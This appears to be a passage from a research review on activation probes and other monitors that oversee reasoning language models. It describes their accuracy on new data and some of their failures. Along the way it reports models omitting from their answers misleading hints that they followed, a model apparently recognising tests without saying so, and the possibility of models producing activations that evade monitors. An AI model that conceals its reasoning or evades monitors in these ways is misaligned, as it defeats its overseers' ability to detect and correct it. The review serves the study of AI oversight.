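The second classifier also had better labels, because it learned from the model's behavior, while the probe had learned from template text with labels copied from the dataset. Some of the gain may therefore come from the labels rather than the curve. Fine detail in the curve seems to matter little for predicting safety, because two of the six groups of features did nearly as well as all six, and the most useful features described where the curve ended.

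In mathematics, the most useful features described how much the curve fluctuated. They added an average of 6 points on problem types left out of training, but for five of the seven models they gave no gain when the classifier was transferred between GSM8K and MATH.

### Moving to new data

A deployed monitor will receive requests unlike those in its training data. The next table shows how much this can affect a probe's performance. All the probes were trained on WildGuardMix, and the AUROCs are averages over the seven models.

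| Method | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Final reading alone | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Curve classifier trained on WildGuardMix | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Curve classifier trained on Aegis | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The two Gemma models lower the average to 0.66, but the other five still average only 0.77. Curve features recover much of the loss without any Aegis data, and retraining the small second classifier recovers most of the rest. But retraining requires labeled examples from the new setting, which developers may not be able to predict.

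Both datasets contain chat requests, so the shift to real use could be larger. Chan and colleagues trained and tested each probe on requests from the same benchmark, and their models had received no safety training after learning to reason. A commercial model would probably refuse most of those requests. Its few unsafe responses might come from unusual prompts, and false alarms would outnumber them, as they do when wrong answers are rare. A model could also learn to produce activations that don't trigger the monitor while still behaving badly.

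### Harmful responses after safe-looking chains

Activations would be most useful where the text gives no warning. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that WildGuard judged the chain safe but the response harmful in 3 to 12% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. They collected 508 of these cases and set each method's cutoff so that it would flag 5% of safe responses. The final reading caught 38% of the harmful responses and the curve classifier 42%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

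Catching 40% is still useful if the text monitor would have caught none. But at those rates, if one response in a thousand were of this kind, the probe would raise more than 100 false alarms for every harmful response it caught.

Some of these cases may be disagreements over borderline content. In one, a user asked for prank call ideas. The model wrote in its chain of thought that the ideas should be harmless, and its response suggested pretending to be a stranded hiker who needed help. WildGuard labeled the response harmful, but the model may have considered the prank harmless, in which case a probe can't be expected to find harmful intent.

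### What each layer of text misses

A monitor that reads only the final answer misses much more than one that also reads the chain of thought. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 cases, the model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young then searched the reasoning and the answer for words related to the hint.

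| Hint mentioned in the reasoning | Hint mentioned in the answer | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 32.4% |
| yes | no | 55.4% |
| no | yes | 0.5% |
| no | no | 11.8% |

When the reasoning mentioned the hint, the answer left it out 63% of the time. On one anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash worked out that A was correct, wrote "But the answer key says C", and answered only "C". The share of cases where only the reasoning mentioned the hint ranged from 20% for Qwen3.5-27B to 95% for Step-3.5-Flash.

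Part of this difference comes from length. The reasoning typically ran to more than 4,000 tokens, while some answers were a single letter, too short to mention anything. Keyword matching is also crude. The list includes common words such as "source" and "pattern", which could appear for other reasons, and it misses paraphrases.

Young suggests using activation monitors for the 11.8% where neither text mentions the hint, but the study didn't test any probes, so it doesn't establish whether they would catch these cases. It also counted a case as influenced whenever the wrong answer matched the hint, but didn't check what the model would have answered without the hint. In some of the 11.8%, the hint may have had no effect, so a probe would have no influence to detect.

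### Activation monitoring at AI companies

AI companies also use activations to oversee their own closed models. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring techniques that inspect activations directly.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder, one of Anthropic's tools for inspecting activations. One language model describes an activation in words, another tries to rebuild the activation from the description, and training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method helped find cases where the model appeared to recognize that it was being tested but didn't mention it in writing. Unlike a probe, the method doesn't need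 a label for each property of interest. But the training doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

Anthropic is interested in activations partly because it is concerned that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As models write out less of their reasoning, text monitors have less to work with, whether or not activation monitors improve.

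The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. Using several together reduces reliance on any one. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, ahead of a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and a human response. An imprecise probe can still be useful in such a system, because a false alarm may lead only to a second check.
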